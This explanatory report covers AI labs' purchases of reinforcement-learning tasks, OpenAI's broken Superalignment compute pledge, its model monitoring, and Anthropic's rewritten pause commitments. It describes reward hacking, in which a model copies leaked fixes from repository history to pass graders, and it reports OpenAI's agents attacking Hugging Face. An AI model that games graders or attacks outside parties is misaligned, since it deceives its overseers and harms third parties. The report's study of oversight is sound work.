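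Kourabi and Patel think the leading labs probably combine the two methods. They also believe buyers are acquiring defunct start-ups just for their private code repositories, which can be used to make tasks. Private code is presumably attractive because a model won't have seen the answers during its general training.

### Graders that models can fool

In the booking example, the vendor may have forgotten to remove later versions of the program from the repository's history. A model that looks there can copy the real fix. Suppose 12 of the 16 passing attempts copied it and only 4 worked out the answer. The grader gives all 16 the same score, so the update reinforces copying in three times as many attempts as honest repair. The lab has then paid for a task and computing that made its model better at finding leaked answers.

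This is a case of reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to teach. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently called resistance to reward hacking the most important mark of quality, and a researcher at one of the newer labs mentioned this trick of looking up future changes. A grader rarely works on the first try, and one founder said that checking one takes "many many iterations".

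Graders can also reject correct work. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅, reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public set of coding tasks, after checking 138 of its problems and finding substantial faults in 59.4 percent. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so one would expect more broken tests among them than in the full set. Still, a lab that trained on those problems would penalise some correct answers.

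Even sound tests measure only part of good programming. One researcher pointed out to Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass while a few are better designed. Another complained that most sellers of website copies quickly generate a buggy site that is useless for training. One founder said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Vendors have to make sure, for example, that contractors aren't using a language model to write the tasks.

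### The price of a task

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. A very complex software task can cost $20,000, but that is rare. The environments in which the tasks run are a separate expense. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like the messaging service Slack. One copy can host hundreds of tasks. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter.

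The computing can cost more than the task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, give the figures for a rough calculation. A lab makes 64 attempts, each attempt produces 100,000 tokens, and the lab reuses the task five times across its research and production runs. At $15 per million tokens, the computing for one task comes to:

64 × 100,000 × 5 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

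Transcripts were growing about fivefold a year, so Erdil and colleagues expected them to reach 500,000 tokens per attempt within a year, which would raise the total cost of training on a task to $2,400. They argued that a lab spending that much would be foolish to save money by buying a bad task for $100, and predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

Erdil and colleagues published this for Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks and gains if expensive ones look worthwhile. Their $15 is the price that Elon Musk's xAI charged customers for output from its Grok 4 model, so it includes the seller's markup. That price is the right figure for a lab that could otherwise have sold the computing. Anthropic may be such a lab, since Tom's Hardware reported that it told investors demand exceeds its capacity. But Tom's Hardware also estimated that Anthropic keeps 85 cents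 of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. At that margin, a lab with spare computing would spend about $360 to produce $2,400 worth of tokens, and a $2,000 task would be the larger expense.

The argument also shows only that bad tasks are wasteful, not that a $3,000 task is better than a $500 one. Some months later, Barber and Denain found that most prices were still below the level Mechanize had predicted, though well above $100.

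Another vendor, Mercor, has published results from training the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model on 1,928 tasks written by specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. On a separate set of 480 problems, the share the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16.11 to 27.29 percent, or by roughly 54 problems. At the prices Barber and Denain heard, the training tasks would have cost between about $390,000 and $3.9 million. The improvement may help explain why labs keep buying tasks, though Mercor was testing its own product.

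Buyers have also become more careful. 虎嗅 reported that by November 2026 model developers were calculating the return on their purchases and comparing results with and without a supplier's data. They blacklisted some suppliers after finding their material disorganised.

### Who buys and who sells

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain also describe this spending only as something Anthropic discussed, and Anthropic has not confirmed spending that much.

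$1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, according to Kourabi and Patel. So if Anthropic did spend that much, a good part probably went on copies of software, exclusive contracts or unusually difficult tasks. The sum would be small compared with Anthropic's spending on computing, which was $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to figures from Tom's Hardware.

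Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, is often a new company's first customer, and sometimes advises on how to build the product. They suggest that it wants many competing suppliers so that prices fall. They believe OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more in total. It has bought copies of hundreds of websites to train ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a browser. At $20,000 each, the copies would cost several million dollars. OpenAI is also building its own data team to avoid paying vendors' margins. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams do the buying, mostly for coding, computer use and machine learning.

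The vendors have changed along with the demand. Scale AI, which helped supply OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT, had revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024. Meta then bought a large stake in it, and several labs mostly stopped using it so that Meta wouldn't learn which data they wanted most. Surge filled much of the gap, and Kourabi and Patel put its revenue run rate near $1 billion. Turing, which OpenAI approached for programmers' work in 2022, now also sells simulated software for models to practise on.

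Mercor began as a recruiting business. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $614 million, about 91 percent of it from model developers, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In July it announced it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that designs environments.

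Run rates in this trade make companies look larger than they are, because they include money that goes straight to contractors. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, gives gross run rates of $2 billion for Mercor, more than $1 billion for Handshake and $500 million for Micro1. Mercor pays out about two-thirds of what it takes in. Investors are enthusiastic even about firms that sell only environments. Palazzolo reported in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that one of these, the two-year-old start-up Fleet, had reached a valuation of $750 million.

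A vendor can sell the same task to several labs or to only one. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much, which is roughly what the vendor would earn by selling the task to four or five labs. A lab gets the same training from a task whether or not its rivals have it, so when it pays four times the price, most of the money goes towards keeping the task from other labs.

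### Files from past jobs and Project Stagecraft

Labs started with coding because tests make code easy to grade. They now also want office tasks such as filing expenses, updating customer records or making slides, which Barber and Denain call "enterprise workflows". Many finished reports and presentations are online, but few come with the manager's request and the material the employee started from.

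OpenAI and the vendor Handshake AI asked contractors to upload real files from past or current jobs, including documents, spreadsheets and code repositories. Contractors were to pair each piece of finished work with the original request, and OpenAI preferred complex work that had taken hours or days. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* relays these details from an investigation by Wired, which had seen an internal document.

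According to the document, contractors had to remove personal and confidential information first, and OpenAI provided a ChatGPT-based tool to help. But contractors still had to judge what was confidential. Someone who deletes a client's name from a spreadsheet may leave in prices and dates that identify the deal, and code can contain the address of a company's private server. Lawyers who spoke to Wired warned that scrubbing could miss such embedded information. The employer may own the file but has no part in the arrangement and may never hear of it. Wired could not establish what audits or contractual safeguards OpenAI and Handshake had.

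In a related project called Stagecraft, contractors invent the work. Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT on everything* (2026) drew on dozens of pages of instructions and interviews with contractors. One contractor said Handshake had employed 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers on Stagecraft, three or four times the number OpenAI reportedly took on in 2022. A spreadsheet of occupations had 439 rows and included commercial pilots, pharmacists, soil scientists and sculptors.

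Each contractor creates a persona from their own field and writes a request as if to a colleague, with reference files and a defined result. In one example, a financial manager at a theatre that hires local musicians for touring Broadway shows needs a payroll spreadsheet based on an excerpt from a union agreement. Handshake reviews each task twice, once with an expert in the field, and OpenAI reviews it a third time. The work must be digital, so a farmer might write a task about planning or accounts but not about repairing a fence.

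It isn't clear how much of this material OpenAI trains on. According to the document that Wired saw, OpenAI wanted the files "so we can measure how well AI models perform on those tasks", and *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (Abdullahi, 2026) also described the project as a test. OpenAI does run such tests. Its published GDPval test covers more than 1,000 tasks in 44 occupations, and experts compare a model's work with a professional's. Stagecraft's guide also mentions evaluating the model, but its training manual told contractors that their work "directly shapes how models understand real professional tasks", which sounds more like training.

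The same task can be used to train a model or to test it, though a lab that trains on a task can no longer use it as a fair test. Vendors mainly sell tasks for training. An employee of one start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for tests by perhaps 10 or 20 to one.

Vendors that store anonymised files from old employers have had trouble protecting even their own contractors' information. Anyone with the link could open the Stagecraft spreadsheet, which contained hundreds of contractors' email addresses. Mercor leaked 4 terabytes of data in a breach, according to 虎嗅, and now faces a class action. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the breach and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子.

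### What the contractors earn

Stagecraft's advertised rate is at least $50 an hour, and Handshake's other listings go up to $500. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering attorneys $400 an hour.

Few people seem to earn these sums full time. In February 2026, Mercor had over 30,000 contractors and was paying them more than $1.5 million a day in total, according to Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Business Insider's reporting. That averages about $50 per person per day, or half an hour's work at the $100 hourly rate the article mentions. On a given day, some contractors must earn far more than this and many must earn nothing.

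The work can also disappear or go unpaid. A communications specialist quoted in bianet's *Humans in the machine* said that a leading lab drastically cut the time allowed for each task, and that she and her colleagues were not paid for tasks that ran over. Some people who worked on OpenAI projects through Handshake told Business Insider that Handshake had refused to pay them up to several thousand dollars after accusing them of breaking its rules. Handshake declined to comment on the pay disputes, and OpenAI did not respond.

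Bad working conditions can also hurt the lab that buys the tasks. A rushed contractor has less time to check a task for loopholes and more reason to let a language model write it. If Mechanize's figures for computing costs are even roughly right, a lab could save $50 on labour and then spend hundreds of dollars training on a defective task.

One contractor told Business Insider, "We all were aware that we were basically training AI to replace us."

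### Learning from customers' code

Labs can also learn from people who use their products. A coding session contains a request, the state of the project at the time, and the model's proposed change. The user then accepts, edits or rejects the change, so the lab gets a rough grade without hiring a grader.

Kourabi and Patel say that selected user data allowed Cursor and Windsurf, two makers of coding tools, to train competitive models without a large lab's resources. Barber and Denain also mention that Cursor can turn user data into training tasks. Neither account establishes what OpenAI or Anthropic does with its customers' code, which depends partly on the terms those customers have accepted. Google could learn a great deal from how people use Docs and Sheets, but Kourabi and Patel think internal politics has held it back.

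China has an open market for such records. People in the industry told Huxiu (虎嗅) that a record of a user's activity can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, roughly $150 to $440, and a complete recording of a piece of work for about 10,000 yuan. These prices are close to American prices for a purpose-built task. The founder of one profitable AI application asked a friend at DeepSeek for technical advice. The friend suggested that he give up the product and sell his users' data, and he was tempted to do so.

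### Buying capability while urging caution

Labs that warn about recursive self-improvement are paying to train models in the skills it would require. Coding has been the largest area of demand, and Google DeepMind's teams have looked specifically for machine-learning tasks. Barber and Denain say that labs build some environments themselves partly because AI research is their own field. OpenAI openly aims to build an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. So the labs can't plausibly present progress towards self-improvement as something they have no part in.

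The purchases alone don't show bad faith, since a frightened lab would also make them if it were racing others. Competition explains the exclusive contracts and customers' departure from Scale fairly well, but it explains Anthropic's early choices less well. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* attributes the company's rise to its early focus on training models to code, and a company that gets ahead this way also puts pressure on others to keep up.

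The vendor market complicates the argument that careful labs should lead, because a lab that pays for a new kind of environment also pays for its supplier to learn how to build one. If Anthropic is the first customer of many start-ups and advises them, as Kourabi and Patel believe, it has helped create an industry that its competitors can hire. Exclusive contracts restrict the resale of particular tasks, but vendors keep their staff and know-how.

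Some of those competitors are Chinese. EconoTimes, citing Forbes, reports an estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Two entrepreneurs gave Forbes the figure, which they said came from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, and it covers much more than environments. The newsletter ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold coding environments to Alibaba, and Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sold environments to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai. Osawa reported in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans an Asian office to win more customers there, including Chinese developers. An American lab that justifies its speed by the need to stay ahead of China is therefore competing in part with Chinese labs that buy from its own suppliers.

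Some of the spending can be justified on safety grounds. Environments let a lab measure what a model can do before releasing it, and graders that resist cheating are useful to anyone who wants honest models. Barber and Denain report that models became less prone to reward hacking over the preceding year, so the effort may have helped. But the same graders can also improve the commercial product, as with CriticGPT. Spending on them would be better evidence of caution if a lab published how much of its budget went to tests of dangerous behaviour.

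A lab would reveal more by declining to buy tasks that train models to do AI research, or by waiting until its safety work had caught up, knowing that a rival might gain from the delay. Barber and Denain quote nobody who had seen a lab do either, but they asked mainly about prices, uses and quality.

Buyers have disclosed few of these purchases themselves. In the table, "confirmed" means that the company has disclosed the activity, "reported" means that journalists or analysts state it as fact, and "inferred" means that analysts say they believe it.

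| Purchase or practice | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and xAI hire staff to build environments | The companies' job advertisements, cited by Barber and Denain | Confirmed |
| OpenAI works with experienced professionals on its GDPval tasks | OpenAI's paper, described by Kourabi and Patel | Confirmed |
| Anthropic spends over $1 billion on environments in a year | The Information, relayed by Barber and Denain | Reported as a discussion; spending unconfirmed |
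| Anthropic uses more than a dozen environment companies | Kourabi and Patel | Inferred |
| OpenAI buys copies of hundreds of websites | Kourabi and Patel | Reported |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind buy from Mercor | The Information, relayed by 茄子 | Reported |
| OpenAI and Handshake collect files from past jobs | Wired, relayed by Outlook Business | Reported, from an internal document |
| OpenAI uses Handshake's freelancers for Stagecraft | Business Insider | Reported, from project documents; the headcount comes from one contractor |
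| Cursor and Windsurf train models on user data | Kourabi and Patel | Reported |
| Alibaba buys coding environments from Mercor | ChinaTalk, relayed by EconoTimes | Reported |
| Moonshot and Z.ai buy environments from Surge | Kourabi and Patel | Inferred |

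## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power for safety

Labs seldom disclose how they divide their resources between safety and capability, but OpenAI made a specific promise on 5 July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, which meant getting AI systems much smarter than humans to do what people intend. OpenAI thought such systems could arrive within the decade and might cause human extinction, and it admitted that it had no way of controlling one.

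Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years by building an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, then running it on vast amounts of compute. They would first need AI systems to help people judge work too difficult to judge unaided, and automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside a model. They planned to test these methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether they were detected.

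### Why safety researchers need chips

Suppose a team wants to know whether its methods can detect a hidden fault in a model. It tests four faults, training a model with each one in three sizes because a result for small models may not hold for large ones. It does each run five times to rule out luck. The experiment takes 60 training runs, which the team can't do without the chips, however many staff it has.

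A chip running a safety experiment can't also train the next product or serve ChatGPT's customers. Labs book capacity years ahead, so they can't quickly buy more, and someone has to choose between teams. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI's management reassessed each team's compute budget every quarter, and that researchers could ask for more "flex" compute in between. A team working on the safety of systems that don't exist yet can't point to expected revenue as a product team can, so it has to rely on managers caring about the problem.

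A fifth of the company's compute would have largely protected the team from this competition. The day after the announcement, AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted Leike: "20% of compute is not a small amount".

### A fifth of what?

OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured "to date", so the amount was fixed as of July 2023. If it had secured 100 units by then, the pledge was 20 units, however much it bought later. If its total then grew to 1,000 units, those 20 would be 2 percent.

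The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a share of a growing total. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team's members whether they would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

The table below shows how much these readings differ if OpenAI's compute is 100 units in the first year, then 250, 500 and 1,000 in the next three. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI did not say in its announcement how much compute it had.

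| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of each year's compute | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 370 | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 level, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 4.3% |
| A fifth of the 2023 level, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.1% |
| The same amount, mostly in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 | 1.1% |

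Safety researchers would get 18.5 times as much computing power under the most generous reading as under the least generous one. The words "to date" rule out the reading in the first row, but the announcement fits any of the other three.

It was also unclear whose work would count towards the pledge. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, so the team might not get the whole 20 percent. But OpenAI also described the team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer, which suggests that those efforts shouldn't count. Some research, such as the work on CriticGPT, would be hard to classify because it fitted the Superalignment plan but could also improve products.

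### What the team received

In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn, writing for Fortune, spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They all said the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They also said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and routinely refused it flex compute.

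According to the sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team of these refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Fortune. The team still published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power had held back its more ambitious ideas.

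The sources disagreed about when the shortage of computing power started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then reinstated him. Sutskever had voted to fire him and never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning, in which case the failed firing can't be the main explanation.

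Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people close to a research team are likely to think it deserves more chips. They also had something to lose by talking, because departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said that he hadn't known about this provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

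Kahn does not report how much compute the team received. OpenAI disbanded the team in mid-May 2024, ten months into the four years. If it was spreading 20 units evenly, it owed only a little over 4 by then, so the team could have received far less than 20 percent while OpenAI was still on schedule. The refused requests are therefore better evidence against OpenAI than the missing total. A company that planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year might also have refused early requests, but it would have had less reason to disband the team so soon.

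### Why Leike left

Leike confirmed part of this account under his own name. When he resigned in May 2024, the same week Sutskever's departure became public, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Fortune's sources said OpenAI had broken the 20 percent pledge, which Leike did not say in those remarks.

Leike's complaint went beyond a shortage of computing power. In messages reproduced in the forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, he argued that OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including on security, monitoring and the effects on society. He worried that the company wasn't on course to solve these problems, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He urged his colleagues to "act with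 the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing" and said he was counting on them (Goldman and Kahn, 2024).

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to match the stakes. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, and emphasized studying models under development over theorizing about future ones. The testing of Codex offers some support for this approach. But in Kahn's account, they did not say whether OpenAI had delivered the compute. The Superalignment plan also relied heavily on experiments, so a preference for experiments doesn't explain why the team couldn't get chips.

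### The teams that followed

OpenAI reassigned the team's roughly 25 members within the company. Goldman and Kahn, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI would fold the team's work into its wider research. By August 2024, nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, according to the headline of Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). OpenAI later dissolved two more teams concerned with the long-term effects of AI. According to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, it dissolved AGI Readiness first and then Mission Alignment in early 2026.

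A fourth team, Preparedness, assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and worked out how to contain them. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, as Constantin (2026) notes in a correction in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Both sides agree that senior staff in areas such as biology and cybersecurity are now responsible for the work, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The dispute is therefore partly about whether specialists in separate areas who report to the same person still count as a team. Adnkronos reports that the team's former leader, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

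OpenAI's alignment research continued after the team closed. In 2026, its *Alignment Research Blog* published work that included a method for finding the conversations most useful for testing a model's safety. But when a company moves people and projects between teams, outsiders have more difficulty telling whether it is keeping a promise about their resources. OpenAI does not appear to have announced which team, if any, took over the 20 percent pledge.

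### The other 20 percent

After its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began using AI to monitor its most capable models during training and testing. In August, it estimated that the monitoring used computing power equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", where inference means running a model to produce output. This figure looks like the one in OpenAI's earlier promise, but it is a share of the monitored compute, and it varied substantially between tasks.

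The 20 percent is measured against the inference that OpenAI monitors, not its total compute. If the company uses 1,000 units in total and monitors 100 units of inference, monitoring uses another 20 units, or 2 percent of the original total. If it monitors 400 units, monitoring uses another 80. OpenAI did not say how much inference it was monitoring, so outsiders can't calculate monitoring's share of its total compute. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* described AI companies as devoting 20 percent of their resources to alignment problems, although the article correctly explains that the figure doesn't refer to OpenAI's chips, budget or staff.

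According to Xataka, the system first examines the model's internal activity at each token with detectors that need little computing power, then passes anything suspicious to increasingly capable AI agents for analysis. If the staff responsible can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, a newer model, it extended the requirement to all use involving tools.

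OpenAI's monitoring commitment is better than its 2023 pledge in one respect, because the computing power it requires rises with the amount of risky activity instead of staying tied to an old total. OpenAI also said that it would not bill customers for the monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). But the company has a strong commercial reason to stop its agents attacking other businesses. It also promised in 2023 to fund research on aligning superintelligence, which is different work from monitoring today's models.

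### Which explanation fits

Competition is a weaker excuse here than it is for releasing models quickly. If OpenAI had spread the 20 units evenly over four years, the share of its compute shown in the table would have fallen from 5 percent in the first year to half a percent in the fourth. A rival would have gained little from that. The excuse is better if OpenAI meant 20 units every year, because giving up a fifth of its compute in the first year would have hurt its ability to compete. But in that case, OpenAI should have foreseen the problem when it made the promise.

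The announcement also invited researchers to apply, and the promise of so many chips presumably appealed to people whose experiments needed them. OpenAI could gain recruits and good publicity before it had handed over much compute. This doesn't show that it made the promise cynically. Sutskever and Leike signed the announcement, and Leike's later resignation suggests that he had taken the project seriously.

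The explanation that best fits the evidence is that OpenAI drifted away from its promise. It made a generous promise, the people who divided up its chips decided each quarter that something else was more urgent, and those most attached to the promise left. But if the shortage existed from the start, as one source said, there was little time to drift, and OpenAI's leaders may never have agreed among themselves on what they were promising.

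The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI may still meet the least demanding reading of its promise, or may already have met it. At 1,000 units a year, 20 units is about one week of the company's compute, and OpenAI could have used that much on alignment research since 2024 without anyone outside noticing.

### How OpenAI could have made the pledge checkable

OpenAI would have needed to state how much compute it had secured by 5 July 2023, in a unit such as hours on a particular chip, and whether that included chips it had ordered but not received. If publishing the total would have helped competitors, OpenAI could have given it to an independent auditor in confidence and published only the percentage of the pledge it had delivered. A quarterly minimum would have prevented it from putting everything off until the fourth year.

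The company would also have needed rules about what counted toward the target. These should have covered experiments that help both safety and products, and distinguished chips set aside for a team from chips the team used. Otherwise OpenAI could have met the target by relabelling product work, or by offering chips when nobody could use them.

By the end of March 2024, nine months into the pledge, 3.75 of the 20 units would have been due on an even schedule. If OpenAI had published a report then showing, for example, that alignment researchers had used 1.2 units and that managers had refused requests for another 2.1, readers could have seen the shortfall two months before Leike resigned. They could also have seen that a lack of worthwhile proposals wasn't the only reason for it. OpenAI probably had most of the numbers for such a report, because it was already budgeting compute by team each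 quarter.

An outside auditor would still have had to check them and be free to publish what it found. OpenAI has since set up an arrangement that could allow this. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes bringing in four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, with a secure on-site workspace and procedures for talking to employees, settling disputes and publishing results. Their assignment is to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so OpenAI would have to extend it before they could audit how the company divides its compute.

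## Promises to pause, and how they were rewritten

Some labs have promised to stop making their models more capable if their safety work falls behind, which could cost them far more than OpenAI's pledge to spend computing power on safety. Anthropic (2023) made the best-known promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's own policy. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with one that depends on what its rivals do.

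### How a stopping rule works

To write a stopping rule, a lab names a capability it considers dangerous and chooses a test to detect it. It then lists the safeguards that a model with this capability would need, and promises to halt if a model develops the capability before those safeguards are in place.

Anthropic organised its rule into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, which meant early signs of dangerous capabilities but no significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic defined catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance with biological weapons, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether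 it could copy itself and survive without human help.

Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make its security good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights. A thief could almost certainly remove the model's safety training for less than 1 percent of what the model cost to train. Anthropic could deploy the model only if leading experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

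A lab can't test a model continuously, so its tests have to give a warning well before the danger point. Anthropic measured this margin in effective compute, which is roughly computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. It aimed for the warning to come at a sixth of the dangerous level, and promised to test after every fourfold increase.

Suppose the danger begins at 60 units and the warning level is 10. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model just below 10 units, finds nothing, and tests again just below 40. The model is then at almost four times the warning level, but it would still have to grow by another 50% to become dangerous. Training could continue within that margin while the evaluators finished their work.

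If a test gave a warning and the security measures weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the test had proved too sensitive, Anthropic could replace it and resume. But if the model really was close to the next level, Anthropic would not resume until it had defined that level and put the security measures in place. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

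### The promise of 2023

Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale "outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". Scaling meant making models broadly more capable, through more computing power or better algorithms.

The company also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". Its partners would have kept access to existing models, so a pause would not have cut off its revenue immediately.

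Anthropic allowed itself one emergency exception. It might loosen its restrictions substantially if, for example, a rogue state was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help defend against it. Anthropic would consult governments first and make its case publicly as far as it could.

Anthropic did not treat ordinary competition as an emergency. In a footnote, it explained that it might lower a model's safety level if the world's defences improved or dangerous information became widely available, but not in response to other companies' models. It wrote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

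But Anthropic's board could change any of these promises after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose the company's directors, and no outsider could hold the company to the old text.

### Smaller changes in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic first rewrote the policy in October 2024. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that rushed tests were worse. It also admitted that its methods could not predict safety margins with confidence, so it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer in the example above.

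In the same revision, Anthropic stopped treating early signs of self-replication as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. A model that showed them would now get more testing. But Anthropic also made the policy stricter in one respect, by adding a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Both changes were fairly small. That month's version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the original as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

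### Version 3.0, clause by clause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't.

| Subject | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model outgrows its safeguards | Anthropic pauses training or delays deployment | Anthropic must delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
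| Rivals release dangerous models | No excuse for Anthropic's own | Anthropic may count this in favour of going ahead |
| Future safeguards | Anthropic defines ASL-4 tests before training ASL-3 models | A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on |
| Evidence about danger | Tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months | A Risk Report every three to six months |
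| Preparing for a pause | Anthropic manages its finances to support one | No equivalent clause |
| Outside checks | Anthropic publishes test results where possible | Outside experts review some Risk Reports, and a third party checks procedures about once a year |

Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as ambitious but "not hard commitments". One of them is to find unconventional ways of securing its models against the world's best-resourced attackers. In the Risk Reports, the company has to describe its models' dangers and safeguards, and explain why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk that rivals' models already pose.

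The reports are an improvement, because under the 2023 policy Anthropic could meet every requirement without publishing an overall argument that going ahead was right. But the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each report. If the argument depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the trust must approve it too. Anthropic may still go ahead even if an outside reviewer publishes a damning assessment.

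The removal of the clause on planning finances around a possible pause has received less attention than the removal of the pause itself. By November 2026, Anthropic owed its suppliers about $70 billion within twelve months. A company still planning for a pause might have signed the same contracts, but it would have had to ask how to pay for them with no new model to sell.

### When Anthropic would still have to delay

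The remaining promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, a much higher threshold than ASL-3. Anthropic would classify a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong safety argument of its own. It must then match or exceed their precautions before going ahead.

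If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but need not delay.

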